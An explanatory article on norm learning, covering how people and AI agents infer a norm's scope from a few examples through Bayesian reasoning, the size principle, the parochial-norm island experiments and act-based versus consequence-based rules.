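# Learning a norm from few examples: how people and machines infer what it covers

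## What a norm covers and why a few examples do not settle it

A norm is a group's shared standard for which conduct is required, permitted or forbidden. Children, migrants and new employees all join groups whose norms they do not know, and robots and language models increasingly do too. Psychologists, roboticists and computer scientists study how these newcomers work out the norms around them, a process called norm learning. Newcomers rarely get a full statement of the rules. They see what most people do and a few incidents, such as a rebuke or a correction. One incident is often enough to show that a norm exists, but it is much harder to tell what the norm covers.

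Suppose an off-duty bus driver, still in uniform, is riding home during the morning rush hour and unwraps a hot pie. The driver on duty tells him to put it away. A passenger who is new to the town has now seen one violation of some norm. The norm could be "no food on the bus", "no hot food", "no eating at rush hour" or "no eating by staff in uniform", and the rebuke fits each of them equally well.

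Real bus rules are about this varied. BMTA's *Passenger Code of Conduct* (2025) lists eating and drinking as infractions, except for vehicle operators who have permission and whose vehicle is not in motion. In northern Australia, NT Government's *Rules for catching a public bus* make an exception only for water in a resealable container. buses.gg's *Food & Drinks Policy* bars food and drink but allows bottled water and anything that stays sealed for the journey. InterCity's *Can I eat and drink on board the bus* welcomes cold food and lidded hot drinks and asks passengers to leave hot food behind. Stagecoach's *Can I take food or drink on the bus?* accepts most things unless they offend or upset other passengers. Any of the five could lie behind the rebuke over the pie (Stagecoach's only if the smell bothered someone). They part company over what the newcomer might bring along tomorrow:

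| Rule | Eating a cold sandwich | Drinking bottled water | Coffee in a paper cup with a lid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMTA | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| NT Government | forbidden | allowed if resealable | forbidden |
| buses.gg | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| InterCity | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Stagecoach | allowed unless it upsets others | allowed | allowed |

The scope of a norm is the set of people, acts and situations that it covers. BMTA's exception involves all three, because it depends on who is eating, whether that person has permission, and whether the bus is moving. If changing a feature of a case can change the norm's verdict, it is a core feature. A surface feature is present in the observed cases but makes no difference to the verdict. Under InterCity's rule the heat of the pie is a core feature and the eater's job is a surface feature, but the reverse is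 true under BMTA's rule, so the incident alone does not show which features are core.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), newcomers must learn the scope of norms, meaning "who different norms apply to and when", as well as the consequences of breaking them. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) adds that a norm holds generally within its scope, however narrow the scope is. The norm of queueing, for example, applies to anyone in any grocery store. Outside the scope, the verdict on the same act can flip. A player may touch the ball with a hand in handball but not in soccer. The relevant features need not be visible at the moment of the act. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for artificial newcomers, includes norms whose verdict depends on the place, the timing,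 what the agent did earlier or what others are doing.

### Counting the rules that fit

We can describe each incident of eating on the bus by three yes/no features: whether the food is hot, whether it is rush hour, and whether the eater is staff. That gives 2³ = 8 situations. If a rule can allow or forbid any combination of these situations, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The pie incident shows whether one of the eight situations is allowed or forbidden, which leaves 128 possible rules.

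The remaining 128 rules don't settle any of the other seven situations, because 64 of them forbid each one and 64 allow it. However many verdicts a learner has seen, the surviving rules still split evenly on every situation without one. After verdicts on seven of the eight situations, a learner who assumes nothing further still has two rules left, and they disagree about the eighth. With ten features there are 1,024 situations and roughly 10³⁰⁸ rules, so waiting for a verdict on every situation is impractical.

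A learner therefore has to restrict its hypothesis space, the set of rules it can consider. One common restriction is to assume that the rule is a conjunction of features of the first violation, so eating is forbidden whenever certain features of that case are all present. Each of the three features is either part of the rule or not, which gives 2³ = 8 candidates. They range from "no eating at all", through "no hot food" and "no eating by staff", to "no hot food for staff at rush hour".

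A second case can narrow the candidates if it changes one feature. Suppose that the next morning another uniformed driver eats a cold sandwich at rush hour. If the driver at the wheel objects, heat was not a condition of the rule. If she sees it and the norm allows it, heat was a condition. Either way, four candidates remain. Two more contrasts of this kind, one for the hour and one for the uniform, leave a single rule. In general, k features give 2^k candidates, and k well-chosen contrasts are enough to identify the rule, so twenty features give over a million candidates but require only twenty contrasts. A second case of a uniformed driver eating a hot pie at rush hour removes no candidates, and neither does a twentieth.

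Changing two features at once may rule out more candidates than changing one, or fewer. If a uniformed driver is rebuked for eating a cold sandwich at noon, the learner can rule out both heat and rush hour as conditions, which leaves two of the eight candidates. If the sandwich is allowed, six remain, and the learner knows only that at least one of the two features matters. With all eight candidates equally likely, this test yields about 0.8 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for the single change. Most newcomers can't choose their cases anyway, and the features tend to occur together in the incidents they see, because people bring hot food on board at mealtimes and staff travel when shifts change.

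Considering only 8 rules instead of 256 can also lead the learner to a wrong rule, as it does with BMTA's actual rule. Each case can be described by whether the eater is a passenger, whether the eater lacks permission, and whether the bus is moving. The first violation has all three features. The learner then sees three more violations, each missing one feature: an operator without permission on a moving bus, a passenger with permission on a moving bus, and a passenger without permission on a parked bus. It drops each feature in turn and concludes that nobody may ever eat on a bus. But an operator with permission on a parked bus may eat, and only that case, out of the eight possible, would reveal the mistake. The true rule forbids the other seven, which no conjunction can do, so it was never among the learner's candidates, and a sound procedure made the learner confident in a wrong rule.

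Counting also presupposes a list of features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) write that a robot learning from human demonstrations has to determine which features of its surroundings are relevant before it can determine how they bear on the goal. They add that people often struggle to specify the behaviour they want in a few demonstrations.

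### What different kinds of evidence rule out

A child learning the word "dog" sees plenty of dogs and hears people name them. Someone learning a prohibition has much less to go on. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that people who comply with a prohibition typically show no behaviour to observe. For example, bus passengers who are obeying a food ban look just like passengers who are not hungry.

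Compliant behaviour is still evidence of what a norm covers. If a passenger who knows the local norms eats an apple in full view, any candidate norm that forbids apples becomes hard to maintain. Such behaviour can show that an act is allowed, but it is much weaker evidence that an act is required, because people often do things that no norm demands. Malle and colleagues observe that many people put milk in their coffee and nobody demands it of anyone else, whereas people do demand that others queue for coffee.

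They suggest some clues for telling norms from habits. Norm-governed behaviour tends to be uniform (people queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways). It often requires people to give something up, since everyone would rather order at once, and it often benefits others. These clues are useful but fallible, because a habit can also be uniform and a kind act can be optional. People also tend to adopt what most of their community does, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conformity bias. This would lead the newcomer to queue, but also to put milk in the coffee, which is only a habit. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on this distinction, using communities whose members have personal habits that nobody enforces.

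A sanction, meaning an observable response of others to a violation, is more direct. It rules out every candidate norm that would have allowed the act, but it does not identify which feature of the act provoked the response. The newcomer had this problem with the pie. The strength of a sanction also suggests how serious the norm is, with a shout implying a more serious one than a frown. But someone has to break the norm first, and Malle and colleagues note that people express disapproval less often in societies where compliance is high, which are the places where one would most want to train a learner. Praise provides little evidence about requirements, because people are rarely congratulated for meeting them, for example by standing in line.

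How much weight sanctions deserve depends partly on how a norm is defined. Li and colleagues define it as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, and in their environment every violation draws an immediate public penalty. Malle and colleagues define it as an instruction to perform or not perform an act in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. By this definition, a norm could exist in a community that has never needed to punish anyone. The first definition makes for a cleaner experiment, but the second seems closer to the newcomer's position, because a norm that everyone keeps would leave no penalties to learn from.

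Unlike a rebuke, a correction indicates what would have been acceptable. "Put a lid on that" labels the open cup as forbidden and the closed cup as allowed. These cases differ in a single feature, which is the kind of contrast that halves the candidates. The correction doesn't show whether the norm also depends on something the two cases share, such as the hour or the person. People seem to give instructions readily. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot mixed instructions with evaluations of what it had done, and chose between them according to how expert the robot seemed and how well it was progressing.

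Stating a rule does not settle what it covers. The buses.gg policy first says that food and drink "is not permitted on the bus", but then says that food which stays sealed is "clearly" permitted, as is bottled water. It also allows a vacuum flask but not a disposable lid, and lets drivers use their discretion. A passenger who had read only a sign stating the ban would misjudge its scope. Malle and colleagues think that norms are rarely stated explicitly, and that a statement always underspecifies both the act and the context. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that part of what a norm requires "often eludes rigid interpretation", which would mean that even a longer sign could not fully specify it.

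A stated reason can rule out interpretations of a norm that a longer sign cannot. InterCity gives safety as its reason for banning hot drinks without a lid, and the comfort of other passengers as its reason for asking people not to bring hot food. Someone who hears the second reason can rule out, without seeing another example, every interpretation that depends on the eater's uniform, because a uniform doesn't affect whether a pie smells. But a cold fish salad complies with the wording and may still defeat the purpose, and the reason alone doesn't settle which takes priority.

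### Weighing the candidates

The count above treated each candidate as either alive or dead. Most real evidence is weaker than that. A driver may not notice the sandwich, or may be too tired to object. Bayes' rule handles evidence of every strength. A learner starts with a prior, which is how probable it holds each candidate rule before seeing the cases. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is how probable those cases would be if that candidate were the true rule. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to one:

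P(rule | cases) = P(cases | rule) × P(rule) / P(cases)

Here P(cases) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all candidates. Elimination is the special case in which every likelihood is 0 or 1.

Suppose only two candidates remain, "no food" and "no hot food", and the newcomer considers them equally probable. Suppose also that people on this bus object to only one violation in five and never to permitted food. If someone eats a cold sandwich, the probability that nobody reacts is 0.8 under "no food" and 1 under "no hot food". Seeing no reaction therefore lowers the probability of "no food" from 0.5 to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. It takes ten cold sandwiches in all, each without a reaction, to lower it to about 0.10. A single rebuke over a cold sandwich, however, would rule out "no hot food" at once. Repeats of the same case add nothing when verdicts are certain, but they help slowly when responses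 are unreliable.

The likelihood also depends on how the examples were selected. If they are drawn from the cases the rule covers, the narrowest rule that fits them gains the most support, and its advantage grows with each example (the size principle). A learner that has seen no verdict on an act may rely on a default, known as a closure principle, such as "what is not forbidden is permitted".

Everything else has to come from the prior. People appear to have useful priors early. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, infants around their first birthday expect different people to use words and tools in the same conventional ways, but do not expect them to share tastes. They caution that this may only be an expectation about what people will do, with no sense yet of what they ought to do. Even so, it lets infants distinguish behaviour that generalises across people from behaviour that does not,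 which is part of working out whom a norm covers.

A learner should probably start by assuming, however, that a norm covers only a narrow range of situations. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a boardroom, and had them type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. They took the seven prescribed actions that people named most often for each scene, and 95% of these came up for only one scene. For permitted actions, the figure was 84%. The experiment measured what came to mind when people saw a picture, so it probably overstates how local norms are. Few people would type "do not steal" for a photograph of a jogging path, even though that norm applies there. Still, a learner that carried every library norm over to the boardroom would often be wrong.

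### What a norm-learning agent has to represent

A learner can only infer distinctions it can store. Malle and colleagues use the properties of human norms to work out what an artificial agent would need. The agent must record whether a norm is a prescription, a prohibition or a permission, because in planning a prescription creates a goal, a prohibition halts the pursuit of one, and a permission leaves current goals in place. It must also tie the norm to a context, which includes the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and the agent's own role.

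The agent also needs two numbers that are easy to confuse. Prevalence is the share of the community that follows the norm. Normative demand is how strongly people insist on it, which for prohibitions ranges from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The two usually rise together, but when norms change, demand sometimes stays strong while fewer and fewer people comply. A learner that tracked only behaviour would then miss how strongly people still insist on the norm. Malle and colleagues propose writing a norm as 𝔻(A, C), a relation between an act A and a context C, where 𝔻 ranges from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Where norms conflict, the agent can compare these values and choose the least serious violation. Finally, the agent needs to organise its norms. Those that belong to the same context should be linked in a network, with strong or widely shared ones at the core,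 so that recognising a library brings up only the library's norms.

The notation has no separate place for whom the norm binds, so the context has to specify this through people's roles. Malle and colleagues warn that inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour, cannot handle norms that apply only to some people unless it is extended. A machine using this method in a classroom would treat the teacher as repeatedly breaking rules that bind only the students.

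Getting the context wrong does similar damage, as a simulation by Sarathy and colleagues shows. Two agents moved from a library into a boardroom while learning what is permitted in each. They learned from the answers of human participants, 42% of whom had judged talking permissible in the library. Each agent's estimate was an interval that narrowed as evidence accumulated. The agent that always knew which room it was in ended with an interval of 0.27 to 0.64 for talking in the library. The other agent was unsure of its location near the boardroom door, so it counted what it saw there towards both rooms and ended with an interval of 0.57 to 0.78. It was more certain because it had used more observations, but its estimate was less accurate, with an interval that excluded the participants' figure.

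In *Norm learning, teaching, and change*, Malle and Chi (2024) keep a version of this scheme, again with six properties of an individual's norm representation, and use it to ask which of those properties change. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that observation alone will not produce a norm-competent agent, because it supplies too few data points for norms that depend so finely on context. Some of their objections concerned the algorithms of the time and may no longer apply. The shortage of data is harder to fix, because there are many candidate rules and people seldom see a violation. Malle and colleagues proposed that designers give the agent a starting set of norms suited to its role and community, which the agent then revises through instruction, observation, others' reactions and its own questions. In Bayesian terms, the starting set acts as a prior, and when the agent has seen only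 a few cases, much of what it concludes about a norm's scope will come from that prior.

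## Four violations on an island: inferring who a rule applies to

A parochial norm applies only to some groups in a population, while an inclusive norm applies to everyone. Most parochial norms are mundane. For example, only cashiers may take money from the register, and only construction workers may operate jackhammers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), who give these examples in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people infer that a rule applies only to certain groups. Explicit teaching is unlikely to be the full explanation, because parents correcting young children mostly say "no!" or "don't!" and rarely add who is exempt.

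In the experiment, two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks share an island of about 100 inhabitants. About 35% of each group wear a ribbon. Participants learn that the island has rules and that they have to figure out one of them. A video then highlights four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labels each one "This is against the rule". Participants next judge some other islanders, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group, and finally a ribbon-wearing visitor, a spiky purple creature called a Zorg. The conditions differ only in the size of the violators' group, which makes up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island.

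A learner can't choose between "no ribbons" and "no ribbons for Glerks" by elimination, because both rules forbid what the four marked Glerks are doing and nobody ever says that a Hibble's ribbon is fine.

### Deriving the size principle

Take the island with 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, where 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons. If the rule binds only Glerks, the island has 7 violators. If it binds everyone, there are 35. Now suppose that whoever made the video drew each example at random from the violators. Any particular ribboned Glerk then comes up with probability 1/7 per draw under the narrow rule and 1/35 under the wide one. For four independent draws:

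P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | wide) = (1/7)⁴ / (1/35)⁴ = (35/7)⁴ = 625

Comparing how likely the video is under each rule gives the same number. Under the wide rule, four out of five violators would be Hibbles, so the chance that all four examples are Glerks is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. Under the narrow rule, that chance is 1.

In general, n examples multiply the odds in favor of the narrow rule by (size of the wide rule / size of the narrow rule)ⁿ. This is the size principle. It makes repeated examples informative even when they rule out nothing new. A second marked Glerk, for instance, multiplies the odds by five again. An earlier conference paper, *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020), illustrates the idea with dice. Someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 with either a four-sided or a ten-sided die. Both dice could produce this sequence, but it is (10/4)⁸,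 or about 1,500, times more probable with the four-sided die.

The evidence weakens quickly as the marked group grows. When the two groups are equal, the wide rule has twice as many violators as the narrow one, so the ratio is 2⁴ = 16. When the marked group is 80% of the island, the ratio is (35/28)⁴, or about 2.4. At 100%, the two rules cover the same islanders and the ratio is 1.

This calculation is simplified, because it lets the same islander come up twice, whereas the video shows four different ones. Counting sets of four different violators gives 35 possible sets under the narrow rule and 52,360 under the wide one, so the ratio rises from 625 to 1,496. In the 80% condition, the ratio rises only from 2.4 to 2.6.

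The model in the 2023 paper uses the marked group's share of the population, β, instead of a count of ribbons. Partington and colleagues set the size of the wide rule to 1 − σ and that of the narrow rule to β(1 − σ), where σ is a small constant. Dividing the likelihoods cancels σ and leaves (1/β)⁴, which gives the same 625, 16 and 2.4. The two methods agree only because ribbons are equally common in both groups. If 14 of the 20 Glerks and 21 of the 80 Hibbles wore them, counting violators would give odds of about 39 to 1, while population shares would still give 625 to 1.

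Bayes' rule turns these ratios into probabilities once the learner has a prior. A learner who initially thinks the two rules equally likely should give the wide rule a probability of 1/626 in the 20% condition, 0.06 at 50%, 0.29 at 80% and 0.50 at 100%. Partington and colleagues compare their participants with this "unbiased" learner.

Calling the model "unbiased" is slightly generous, since it considers only two rules. A narrower rule would cover just the four marked Glerks. When the calculation allows repeated draws, the examples are (7/4)⁴, or about 9, times as likely under that rule as under the rule for all Glerks. If every logically possible rule had the same prior, the winner would always be one that covers only the examples. The model avoids this by leaving such rules out of its hypothesis space, which is already a strong assumption about what norms are like. Few people infer such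 rules, but in the second study, 10 of the 198 rules that children put into words were of the form "only certain Glerks cannot wear hats".

### When the examples do not come from the violations

The factor of 625 depends entirely on how the four Glerks came to be in the video. In the 2020 paper, Partington and colleagues state that the learner assumes the violations are random, independent draws from the cases the true rule covers. Statisticians call this strong sampling. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* describes it as picking examples because they have the property in question. Under weak sampling, the learner relies on the labels and assumes nothing about why it is seeing these cases. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* compares models of both kinds, and only the strong-sampling model treats the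 absence of a sentence type as a sign that it is ungrammatical.

Suppose a guard patrols only the Glerk quarter and stops four people there for wearing ribbons. He never meets a Hibble, so under either the narrow or the wide rule he could have stopped any of the same 7 Glerks. Each draw has probability 1/7 either way, so the ratio is 1 and the four examples carry no information about whether Hibbles are free to wear ribbons. The same holds if somebody picks four islanders for reasons unrelated to the rule and asks a local to label them. The local would label four ribboned Glerks "against the rule" whichever rule was true.

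Suppose the food ban in the earlier example covers everyone on the bus, but the driver corrects only her colleagues. A passenger who applies the size principle without allowing for selective enforcement will become more confident with each rebuke that the ban covers only staff. Selective enforcement of a general rule can produce the same sanctions as a rule that applies to only one group.

If the learner thinks there is even a 10% chance that the video's maker had decided beforehand to show only Glerks, the likelihood under the wide rule becomes 0.9 × (1/35)⁴ + 0.1 × (1/7)⁴. The odds for the narrow rule then fall from 625 to just under 10. Seeing more marked Glerks would barely raise the odds, which can never exceed 10 to 1.

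*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* contrasts strong sampling with pedagogical sampling, in which a teacher chooses examples by considering what the learner will infer from them. A helpful teacher who wanted to convey an island-wide ban would surely mark a Hibble or two. Four Glerks from such a teacher should therefore be stronger evidence that the ban covers only Glerks than four Glerks drawn at random. The video only highlights four wearers in turn, so it leaves all of these readings open.

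### What adults and children inferred

In the first study, 480 adults each did the task twice, once with ribbons and once with another item such as hats. Partington and colleagues scored a trial as parochial if the participant applied the rule to another wearer from the marked group but not to the wearer from the other group or to the visitor. They left out 12% of trials because the answers fitted none of their categories. Among the remaining trials, the share scored as parochial was 54% when the marked group made up 20% of the island, 45% when it made up 50%, 43% at 80% and 19% at 100%.

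People became less parochial as the marked group grew, as the size principle predicts. But between the 20% and 80% conditions, the evidence for the narrow rule drops from 625:1 to 2.4:1, while the share of parochial trials drops by only 11 percentage points. The paper gives p = 0.002 for the difference between the 20% and 50% conditions, but the coefficient and standard error reported with it (0.406 and 0.18) imply a value closer to 0.02. The largest drop comes in the 100% condition, where no second group lives on the island, so that drop is poor evidence that people weigh proportions.

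The trend is clearer in the rules that participants wrote in their own words. Among adults who stated a rule, 70% gave a parochial one in the 20% condition, 67% at 50%, 50% at 80% and 22% at 100%.

Adults' confidence showed the opposite pattern to the model's. An unbiased learner would be almost certain of the narrow rule in the 20% condition and completely undecided at 100%. On a seven-point scale, adults were less confident at 20% (4.38 on average) than at 100% (5.06). This may be because "no ribbons" feels like a complete rule, whereas "no ribbons for Glerks" leaves people wondering why.

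In the 20% condition, 42% of answers applied the rule to the visiting Zorg, who wore a ribbon, but only 28% applied it to a ribboned Hibble. Neither of the model's two rules would cover a newcomer and exempt a long-standing resident. In 2020, Partington and colleagues tried to predict the visitor results by assuming that a wide rule almost certainly covers the Zorg (0.99) and a narrow one almost certainly doesn't (0.05). With 28% of people holding the wide rule, this gives about 0.31, well below 0.42. It would explain the gap if some participants reasoned that Hibbles had been wearing ribbons without anyone marking them, while no Zorg had been around to mark. Their rule would then be "everyone except Hibbles", which the model doesn't include. If this happened, it is fairly good evidence that people treat unmarked cases as informative, which is the core of the size principle.

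The second study tested 120 children over video calls, 30 at each age from 5 to 8, using only the 20% and 80% conditions. Among 7- and 8-year-olds, 17 of 51 scorable trials were parochial when the marked group was small and 8 of 45 when it was large. Among 5- and 6-year-olds, the figures were 4 of 47 and 7 of 45, if anything a difference in the opposite direction. In both conditions, the younger children applied the rule to everybody, including the visitor, in well over half of their trials.

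The evidence for the older children is weaker than for the adults. Across all the children, group size had no significant effect by itself, only in interaction with age. Each child also contributed two trials, and the regression as Partington and colleagues describe it has no term for the individual child, so its p-value of 0.01 is probably too low. However, the children's own statements of the rule did vary with the proportions. Of the interpretable statements, 45% were parochial in the 20% condition and 31% in the 80% condition, and Partington and colleagues report that even the younger children's statements varied this way.

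Trouble with proportions probably doesn't explain the younger children's judgments. Partington and colleagues cite earlier work in which 3- and 4-year-olds watched someone take blue flowers from a box that held mostly red circles. The children inferred that the person liked blue flowers, an inference that depends on how rare the flowers were. Young children may instead have a stronger expectation that rules apply to everyone, which four examples can't overturn.

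### Why people infer wider rules than the model

Adults were also more inclusive than the unbiased learner in every condition. The table compares the share of adult judgments that applied the rule to the other group's wearer with the model's probability for the wide rule. The last column gives the prior odds that a Bayesian learner would need to match the adults.

| Marked group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule from four examples | Wide rule, unbiased learner | Wide rule, adults | Prior odds needed, wide to narrow |
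|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |

Learners must have some bias toward inclusive rules. The narrow rule is always the smallest one that fits, so a learner with equal priors would never come to favour a wide rule on evidence from one group, however large that group was. Partington and colleagues suggest that the bias could be an overhypothesis, a general expectation about rules that people have learned from earlier rules. Here, the expectation would be that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. That is plausible for people who have seen many "no smoking" signs and few signs that name a group.

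But a fixed prior doesn't fit the numbers, as the last column shows. A prior strong enough to explain the 20% condition would make nearly everyone inclusive at 80%. The 2020 paper plots learners with prior odds from 2 to 1 up to 200 to 1, and no single curve could pass through all the results. Partington and colleagues also mention that people may give a hypothesis a boost after seeing the evidence, for instance because it is simpler, as "no ribbons" is simpler than "no ribbons for Glerks". But a constant boost would have the same problem as a constant prior, since both multiply the odds by the same amount in every condition.

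The comparison also treats the share of people who gave an answer as if it were one person's degree of belief, but people may differ. If each participant picked whichever rule seemed likelier, 28% of them would need prior odds above 625 to 1 in favor of the wide rule to choose it in the 20% condition. More plausibly, about a quarter of participants took the rule to be about ribbons and never considered the groups.

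Doubt about the sampling would also help. Suppose people start with odds of 7 to 3 for the wide rule, as the 100% condition suggests, and see a one-in-five chance that the video's maker had decided beforehand to show only one group. They should then extend the rule to the other group with probability 0.32, 0.37, 0.55 and 0.70 in the four conditions. The adults' figures were 0.28, 0.39, 0.48 and 0.70. Two adjustable numbers can fit four points fairly easily, so this is only weak evidence. A simple test would be to tell some participants that a computer had drawn the four at random from all the violators, and others that a guard had patrolled one village.

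The instructions may also have contributed to the inclusive bias. Participants were asked to find one of "the island's rules", which suggests a rule for everyone on the island. The groups also differed only in name and appearance, and Partington and colleagues acknowledge that children may need to know more about two groups before they expect them to have different norms. The evidence supports the inclusive bias well as a description of what people did in this task, but it is unclear whether they would show the same bias if the wording changed.

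### Is naming a group enough?

Many psychologists explain parochial norms differently. On the group-bias account, a learner who thinks of people as belonging to groups automatically assumes, without counting examples, that a group's members should do what the group does and that the norm applies only to them. The account also explains how children can learn a norm's scope from one case without being told who is exempt, as any theory in this area must.

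Much of the evidence comes from *So it is, so it shall be* (Roberts, Gelman and Ho, 2016). The researchers described harmless habits of two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, such as the kind of berries each group eats, without mentioning any rule. When they then showed individuals who did what the other group does, children aged 4 to 13 judged that this was bad. The tendency declined with age and adults did not share it, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. Roberts and colleagues proposed that group regularities work by "rather automatically fostering a negative evaluative stance". Chalik and Rhodes went further in a 2020 chapter and wrote that children assume all norms are "bounded by some type of category".

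The island experiment holds constant everything this account relies on. The groups have the same names and looks in every two-group condition, and ribbons are equally common in both groups. If naming the groups were enough to limit the rule to one group, the 20%, 50% and 80% conditions should have produced the same results. Adults' responses differed between conditions, which counts against the strong version of the account, though the differences were modest and the parochial share hardly changed between 50% and 80%. The 5- and 6-year-olds are a bigger problem for the account because they knew there were two groups, saw violations in only one, and still mostly applied the rule to everyone.

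Both accounts predict that many people will be parochial when the marked group is a small minority and that rules will be wide when there is only one group on the island, so these results don't distinguish between the accounts.

The two lines of research also test different things. Roberts and colleagues told children how the groups' habits differed and asked whether those habits were binding. Partington and colleagues removed any difference in habits, told participants outright that something was against the rule, and asked whom the rule covered. The size principle does not explain why a child who hears that Hibbles eat a certain berry should think that a Hibble *must* eat it. People make that inference fairly often, and *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews evidence that adults as well as children confuse what is frequent with what is required. In a survey in 30 European countries, for example,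 people who thought a questionable behaviour more common also tended to find it more justifiable. A defender of the group-bias account could reasonably say that the island experiment does not count against this part of it.

The youngest children insisted most on group boundaries in the berry studies and least on the island. The form of the evidence may explain this difference. A sentence like "Hibbles eat red berries" presents the habit as a property of a kind of creature, while pointing at four individuals does not. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) used such sentences in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*. Adults read, for example, that purple berries are unsafe for Glerks, and then wrote a summary for the next person, as if teaching a Glerk child. Over four rounds of retelling, average agreement that the act was forbidden for Glerks rose from 3.48, the baseline among readers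 who wrote no summary, to 4.32 on a six-point scale. Participants were told the group from the beginning, so they didn't have to infer from a sample who the rule covered. Partington and colleagues also remark that studies with invented groups often produce judgments biased towards the in-group, which is some support for the rival view from a team that includes two of its critics.

*Is children's norm learning rational?*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, argues that the earlier studies were wrong to measure bias by comparing children's answers with chance. If the evidence favours a narrow rule, a rational child will give narrow answers far more often than chance. Across 40 effect sizes from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, the meta-analysis found that children's answers were about as narrow as the evidence warranted, or wider. The point about chance seems right, but it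 is harder to say what the evidence warrants when it consists of a general statement about a group. As the 2023 paper acknowledges, people accept such statements both when nearly all members fit and when only a few do, so there is no obvious number to put into the likelihood.

Moral norms may work differently from rules about ribbons. Rhodes and Chalik (2013) found that children aged 3 to 9 saw harm as breaking an intrinsic obligation only when it happened within a group. In later research by Chalik and Dunham, as Yeshiva University reports, 4- and 5-year-olds spontaneously assumed that new moral rules were particularly important within group boundaries. These findings are about whom a norm protects, whereas the island task is about whom it binds, so they aren't straightforward evidence that children expect norms to bind only one group. The same ambiguity affects a famous example that Partington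 and colleagues borrow from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. That norm binds every Mbuti but doesn't protect the villagers. A child could likewise believe that a rule against hitting binds everyone and that hitting one's own side is worse. Partington and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to norms with both an agent and a victim.

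They argue that people can end up with a parochial norm without any group bias, because an ordinary learner with one-sided evidence will arrive at one anyway. If so, the remedy for a troubling parochial norm is better evidence. On the island, a single Hibble marked for wearing a ribbon would rule out the Glerks-only rule, no matter how many Glerks had been marked before. They do not claim to have ruled out group bias in ordinary life, where it could still shape which evidence people look for and which evidence children get to see.

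## One violation: does the rule forbid causing an outcome or also allowing it?

The island experiment was about whom a rule binds. A single incident also leaves it unclear whether the rule forbids only causing an outcome or also allowing it. Suppose a community garden has a heated greenhouse. On a cold morning Mina props its door open, and an older member tells her this is against the rules. In the afternoon the wind blows the door open, and Tom notices but leaves it open. A newcomer who saw all this knows that Mina broke a rule, but not whether Tom did.

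Tom has done nothing wrong if the rule is "don't open the door", but he has broken it just as Mina did if the rule is "don't let the door stand open". The first rule is act-based. Nichols (2021), in *Rational rules*, defines an act-based rule as one that prohibits producing certain consequences but not allowing them to occur or persist. A consequence-based rule, like the second, also prohibits allowing them.

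People sometimes describe the wider rule as an instruction to minimise the bad outcome, as May (2023) does for promise-breaking in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, but a minimising rule is slightly different. If Tom could reach and shut two other open doors only by opening this one, a rule that minimised open doors would require him to open it, while the act-based rule would forbid it, so neither rule contains the other. The comparison is simpler if the consequence-based rule forbids both opening the door and leaving it open, because every breach of the act-based rule is then also a breach of the consequence-based one.

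### What people infer, and the size principle's explanation

To study which kind of rule people infer, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, showed participants violations in which someone caused an outcome, then asked them to judge new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, participants also counted cases with other actions and outcomes as violations, but not cases in which someone had failed to prevent the outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, add that a single violation was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule.

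Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, since the act-based rule is narrower. Suppose that over a winter members open the greenhouse door 20 times, and people pass the open door without shutting it 40 times. The act-based rule then has 20 violations and the consequence-based rule has 60. If Mina's case is a random draw from the violations, its probability is 1/20 under the first rule and 1/60 under the second, so it favours the act-based rule by 3 to 1. Four such cases, all openings, would favour it by 81 to 1.

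Children probably get many examples of this kind. May notes that, judging from everyday experience and a corpus of recorded conversations, adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. A child who hears "don't break your promises" a hundred times, and never hears "don't let your brother break his", has good reason to think the rule covers only her own promises.

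The same reasoning can explain why people distinguish intended harm from harm they merely foresee. In May's example, one child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, while another sets off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry. Intended outcomes are a subset of foreseen ones, so a learner who has seen only intentional violations should favour a rule against intentional harm.

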